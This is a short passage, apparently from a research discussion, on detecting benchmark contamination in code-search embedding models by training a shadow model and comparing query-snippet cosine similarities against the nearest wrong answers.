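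These methods examine generated text, which an embedding model doesn't produce. A version for code search could train a shadow embedding model on half the benchmark, then identify pairs seen in training from the cosine similarity between each query and its snippet, and how far that exceeds the query's similarity to the nearest wrong answers. Even perfect identification wouldn't show whether the model would have ranked those pairs as highly without having seen them.
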